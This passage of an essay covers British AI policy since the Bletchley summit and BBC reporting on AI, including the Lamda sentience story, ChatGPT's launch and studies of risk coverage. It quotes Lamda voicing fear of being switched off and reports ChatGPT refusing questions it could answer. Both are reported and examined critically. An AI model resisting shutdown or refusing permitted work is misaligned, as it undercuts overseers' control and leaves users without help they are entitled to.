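An article on the business site TechRound uses the same quotation and seems to follow the BBC's account. It says that by 2025 generative AI could help violent groups "assemble knowledge on physical attacks", including those with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Attackers would still have trouble getting the knowledge, raw materials and equipment, but AI was lowering those barriers. Companies were trying to block such uses, with varying success.

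Of the threats in the government paper, the BBC chose for its headline the one readers were most likely to encounter. Criminals already sent fraudulent emails, and it was easy to see how a chatbot would improve them. As a result, a paper that did not rule out an existential threat reached readers mainly as a story about hackers. The BBC had put extinction in a headline in May, but the news then was that famous people had signed a statement about it.

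### The summit and its agenda

That same week, Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute and said the government would not "rush to regulate". The government therefore went into the summit taking the risks seriously but with no immediate plans for a law.

The summit was held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which did not limit what companies could build. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the declaration a landmark agreement on AI's opportunities and risks and the need to work together. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's review of the new institute's early work, recalls the conclusion that powerful AI had the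 potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments could accept that wording without agreeing that AI might wipe out humanity.

Critics thought the agenda was too narrow. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity that shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. The UK government described the discussions as "broad and inclusive". One of the four round tables on risk did cover harms to society, including harms to elections, and the declaration mentions bias and privacy.

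But restricting the summit to frontier AI left a lot out. An employer can discriminate with a simple program that sorts job applications, which is not frontier AI. The government said existing regulators would deal with such tools under the white paper. That division of work is reasonable if the regulators have the money and powers to do their part, but the white paper had given them no new powers. The critics' complaint was therefore at least as much about weak domestic policy as about the summit. Without a confirmed summit report by Vallance, we cannot fairly say how he treated that complaint.

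### Competition between AI companies

In April 2024 one of those existing regulators, the Competition and Markets Authority, said it had "real concerns" about the market for general-purpose models. It had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that companies controlling the chips, data or routes to customers would use that control to keep out rivals. Renieris had complained to the BBC a year earlier about a similar concentration of power.

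The authority then examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It decided that none of them qualified for a full investigation under the merger rules. An existing regulator had noticed a problem in its own field, as the white paper intended, but those rules were written for ordinary takeovers.

Vallance is not confirmed as an author of a BBC report about these concerns, or of any BBC article about British AI policy in 2025 or 2026.

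### The institute and the law since 2023

The institute was the summit's most durable result. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute tests advanced models and studies their risks, but it is not a regulator.

The institute relies on AI companies' cooperation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff of about 100 had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The staff tell the company what they found, and the company tries to fix it and reports back. The expert criticism gives companies a reason to take part, but they can refuse, and the institute can't stop them from releasing a model.

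In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias. That list includes near-term harms, such as fraud and child abuse, but also biological weapons, which could conceivably kill on an enormous scale, so the change was not clearly the retreat from existential risk that it is sometimes taken to be. Bias, the example the BBC had put to Warner, lost priority most clearly. The institute has continued some research on everyday use, and found in 2025 that nearly a tenth of people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week.

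In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later Britain still had no general AI law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the government as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

On 12 October 2026 the government announced new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that they included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Ministers also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government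 very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would differ greatly from testing by agreement, although a British inspector might find it hard to enforce an order against a laboratory in California.

Legal compulsion could leave the institute with less information, because companies that now share it freely might start to share only what the law requires. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, but wrote that it was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

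MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The report listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, a "power to stop" and statutory powers to access models. Warner had asked for audits and raised the possibility of a ban in June 2023. The committee also listed liability and redress. Redress had been one of the white paper's five principles.

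## Chatbots, jobs and deepfakes, and how the coverage compares with other news

The BBC was covering problems with AI chatbots well before the warnings of spring 2023. It reported in June 2022 on a Google engineer who believed a chatbot had feelings, and in December 2022 on the launch of ChatGPT. Neither byline is confirmed. Both stories use the sub-heading "Its master's voice" and mention HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, so the same person may have written or edited them, but that person wasn't necessarily Vallance. His confirmed work on the everyday harms of AI is mostly on *Tech Life*.

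### The engineer who thought Lamda had feelings

Lamda (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a Google system that generated conversation. Blake Lemoine, who worked in the company's Responsible AI division, believed it might be sentient. He wanted Google to treat it as an employee and seek its consent before experimenting on it. Google put him on paid leave.

In the BBC's *Google engineer says Lamda AI system may have its own feelings*, the engineer's evidence was a conversation that he and a colleague had with the system. Lamda's replies included "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person". Other replies described feeling happy or sad at times, and a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death for me".

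Lamda's reply about being a person is weaker evidence than it looks, because it answered a leading question. Lemoine had just told Lamda he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said that Lamda tended to go along with leading questions and with the pattern a user set. The BBC printed Lemoine's question near the top and Gabriel's explanation much further down, without connecting the two.

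Gabriel also pointed out that if someone asks such a system what it's like to be an ice cream dinosaur, it can produce text about melting and roaring, which nobody would take as a report of real experience. A system that has learned from human conversation will produce sentences about fear whether or not it is afraid, so we can't tell from the sentences whether it is. This defeats Lemoine's argument, but it doesn't prove that Lamda felt nothing. Google said it had "lots of evidence against" sentience, but the article doesn't describe the evidence.

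Google's denial is in the fourth paragraph. Further down, the BBC quoted tweets by two outside academics. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford compared the claim to a dog hearing a voice from a gramophone and thinking its master was inside. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wrote that people are prone to anthropomorphise, or see human qualities in things, on "the shallowest of signals". She cited Eliza, a very simple early program. Popular versions of it turned a user's statements into questions, as a therapist might. Both academics explained how an intelligent person could make this mistake, but neither offered a test for sentience. The BBC mentioned that philosophers had debated the matter for decades but did not quote any.

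The report still ends with Lemoine, who said that "rather than thinking in scientific terms" he had listened to Lamda "as it spoke from the heart". This quotation probably did little to help his case, even though ending a report with one side usually helps that side.

The BBC also reported some ethicists' argument that if even an expert could come to believe Lamda had a mind, companies should tell users when they are talking to a machine. That argument holds whether or not Lamda had feelings, because the harm is to the person who is misled.

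Google dismissed Lemoine in July 2022 and released Bard, a public chatbot built on Lamda, the following year. Researchers have since given the wider question more serious attention, on better grounds than his. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), many philosophers now take seriously the idea that existing models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Philosophers have also recently begun to ask about valenced states, which feel good or bad, partly because they worry that people could create AI systems that suffer.

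*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who argue that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", which they distinguish from felt emotions. The paper raises two difficulties. Joy and anger have a bodily component in people, and it is unclear what would correspond to that in a model. A model might also have no valenced states and simply have learned from its training data to respond as though it did. Gabriel made much the same objection in 2022, and it is still hard to answer.

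### ChatGPT's first week

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The BBC's *ChatGPT*, published within days, opens with the news that the chatbot had passed a million users in less than a week. The third paragraph reports OpenAI's warning that the chatbot could produce problematic answers and show bias.

Much of the evidence about ChatGPT's faults came from OpenAI, which said that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that training it to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. The BBC also reported that Microsoft had apologised in 2016 for offensive posts by its Twitter bot, Tay, and that Meta's BlenderBot 3 had criticised Mark Zuckerberg in a conversation with a BBC journalist. A Mashable writer who tested ChatGPT found it much harder to provoke.

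The BBC also asked ChatGPT whether AI would take the jobs of human writers. It answered no, because the writer would still create the final product. The answer was worthless as evidence about jobs, since it reflected only what OpenAI's training had made the model likely to write. The BBC called the chatbot "a cautious interviewee" and joked that only a question about HAL had seemed to trouble it, then attributed this to a random error. The joke is harmless enough, but six months earlier the BBC had reported Mitchell's warning about the habit of attributing human feelings to machines.

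Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, made the most substantial criticism. She worried that AI might perpetuate disinformation and disrupt institutions that rely on written work, since a chatbot could write a passable school essay, job application or grant application. She also raised concerns about copyright and privacy, because developers often train such systems on data collected unethically from internet users. She expected some benefits too, though nobody could yet name them. Emily Bell, of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, feared that "bilge" would overwhelm readers. One question-and-answer site had already had to curb a flood of AI-generated answers.

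Disputes soon arose over the concerns Kind raised. Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 over its handling of personal data, and in December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Apart from the joke about HAL, the article does not mention AI escaping human control. When the BBC was reporting on a product rather than a warning, it wrote about how the product might affect schools, publishers and users.

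### Jobs and deepfakes

The article's passage on work has the sub-heading "Jobs threat" but contains hardly any evidence of one. Some users had asked whether journalists' jobs were at risk, and Bell's worry about bilge was more about the quality of what people would read.

Goldman Sachs's well-known figure of 300 million jobs exposed to automation comes from an analysis the bank published in March 2023, according to Fortune (2024). A job is exposed if AI could do some of its tasks, so the bank was not predicting 300 million redundancies. The BBC cited this forecast, with a note of caution, in its report on the pause letter.

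Goldman's economists have since estimated how many people will actually lose their jobs. In a calculation that Fortune (2026) reported in January, they assumed that AI would raise labour productivity by 15%. They applied the historical relationship between productivity gains from technology and job losses, and concluded that AI would displace 6–7% of jobs as businesses adopt it. They expected unemployment to rise by only about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or roughly a million people. The two results are compatible if the losses are spread over years and most of those affected find other work.

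The calculation depends on AI displacing workers at about the rate earlier technologies did. Anyone who expects AI to match people at nearly every task would reject that assumption, since displaced workers would then have few other jobs to take.

By July, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs was estimating that AI might displace about 9% of the American workforce, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Goldman Sachs Economist Warns AI May Displace 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). If the January and July figures measure the same thing, the forecast rose by 30% to 50% in six months. Briggs also thought the disruption might be temporary, because new technology has usually created new kinds of work. The BBC's caution about the 2023 forecast now looks sensible.

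Vallance has no confirmed news article on deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings or images that imitate real people. His closest coverage is an early 2024 edition of *Tech Life* that examined voice cloning, the technique behind audio deepfakes. His later edition on chatbots dealt with another kind of misinformation, in which chatbots persuade people with false facts rather than fake recordings.

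### What studies of the coverage found

Narayanan objected in 2023 that the pause letter focused on speculative risk, and critics have made a similar complaint about the press. Two academic studies counted what news outlets published about AI, and a third looked closely at the BBC.

In *Unraveling generative AI in BBC News*, Lao and You analysed 78 BBC articles about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video. They examined what people used the technology for, how it affected them, what they needed to know about it and who was responsible for governing it. They found both good and bad effects on everyday life, and they gave government the main role in coordinating the response. These findings fit a newsroom that paid attention to present harms, but they neither support nor refute the complaint. Lao and You didn't set out to compare those harms with extinction, and a sample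 of stories about generative AI could easily leave out stories about AI in general.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared AI coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage from the six months after. They searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian), including the BBC. Removing duplicates and irrelevant pages left 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences about AI.

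The researchers then used software to label each sentence with "semantic frames", standard descriptions of a situation and the roles in it. Semantic frames are narrower than the framing of a news story through its headline and order. In a question about why artists warn against AI-generated images, the software finds a Warning frame with the artists as the speaker. The researchers counted frames to measure how often AI appeared in descriptions of danger, or in roles that writers normally give to people. Two annotators also classified samples of 200 sentences by hand.

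Media attention rose tenfold after the launch. Coverage focused more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely to dangers and risks. Ryazanov and colleagues also saw signs that outlets were describing different types of threat and ascribing different human qualities to AI.

This gives the complaint some support, since talk of danger did increase. But sentences about fraud and extinction are both about danger, so the increase alone can't show that attention shifted from present dangers to distant ones. The sample also ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so it included all three of that spring's warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the changes. They analysed only sentences that mention AI explicitly, so "it could wipe out humanity" would not have counted.

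Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) tested the complaint more directly in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify articles that reported effects of AI and summarise the negative effects, which produced 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. To check the selection, one researcher labelled 300 articles by hand. The model scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed articles and false alarms.

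The researchers sorted the harms into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed in order by legal rights, content safety, cognitive, existential and environmental risks. This ranking is good evidence against the complaint that the press wrote more about extinction than about present harm. The mix varied with the outlets' political leaning.

It is weaker evidence about prominence. A count of harms in the BBC's report on the extinction statement would include one existential risk and several near-term ones, but someone who saw only the headline would have read only about extinction. An average over almost three years could also hide a few weeks in 2023 when existential risk dominated.

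None of the three studies measures Vallance's work separately. Ryazanov and colleagues didn't collect reporters' names, Allaham and colleagues compared countries and outlets, and Lao and You studied BBC News as a whole. A study of individual reporters would be feasible and probably worthwhile. Nguyen and Hekman, whose research Ryazanov and colleagues review, found that a few "AI alpha journalists" write a disproportionate share of the coverage. Cade Metz, the New York Times reporter who broke the story of Hinton's departure, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in their sample.

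AI coverage also relies heavily on a small group of experts. In another study covered by the same review, Brennen and colleagues found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in 30 years of British and American coverage. Only 6% of the experts were women. If anything like that held in 2023, the weight the press gave to extinction depended heavily on the views of a few well-known men, and two of the most famous had just started to worry about it.

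### Whether extinction crowds out present harm

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the wider dispute behind Narayanan's complaint. Critics of the focus on extinction say it diverts funding and researchers as well as attention. Some add that well-off people find extinction more interesting than other dangers because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone.

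Those who worry about extinction reply that the critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and some dispute that their own cause gets the larger share of resources. They also compare dealing only with present harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, which assumes that disaster is coming, the point in dispute. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to this disagreement over how likely AI is to escape control. They attribute the rest partly to values, since one side wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Counting articles can't settle either question, so it can't establish how much coverage the risk of extinction deserved.

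Bristow and colleagues also think the picture of two camps is a caricature. Many people fit neither, and the supposed opponents back many of the same policies. The usual labels are misleading too. "Near term" suggests that bias and discrimination will soon pass, when they will be around for the foreseeable future. Loss of control is called "long term", but it could do serious harm within a decade. A critic who accuses the press of favouring "distant" dangers assumes that they are distant, which Hinton and other signatories of the extinction statement would deny.

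The two subjects also probably do not compete for space in the news. If coverage of AI grew tenfold, the number of articles on near-term harms would have fallen only if their share of the coverage had dropped to less than a tenth of its earlier level. The ranking by Allaham and colleagues makes a drop that steep very unlikely. But readers and ministers did not have ten times as many hours to spend on AI, so they could have paid less attention to near-term harms even while newspapers were printing more about them.
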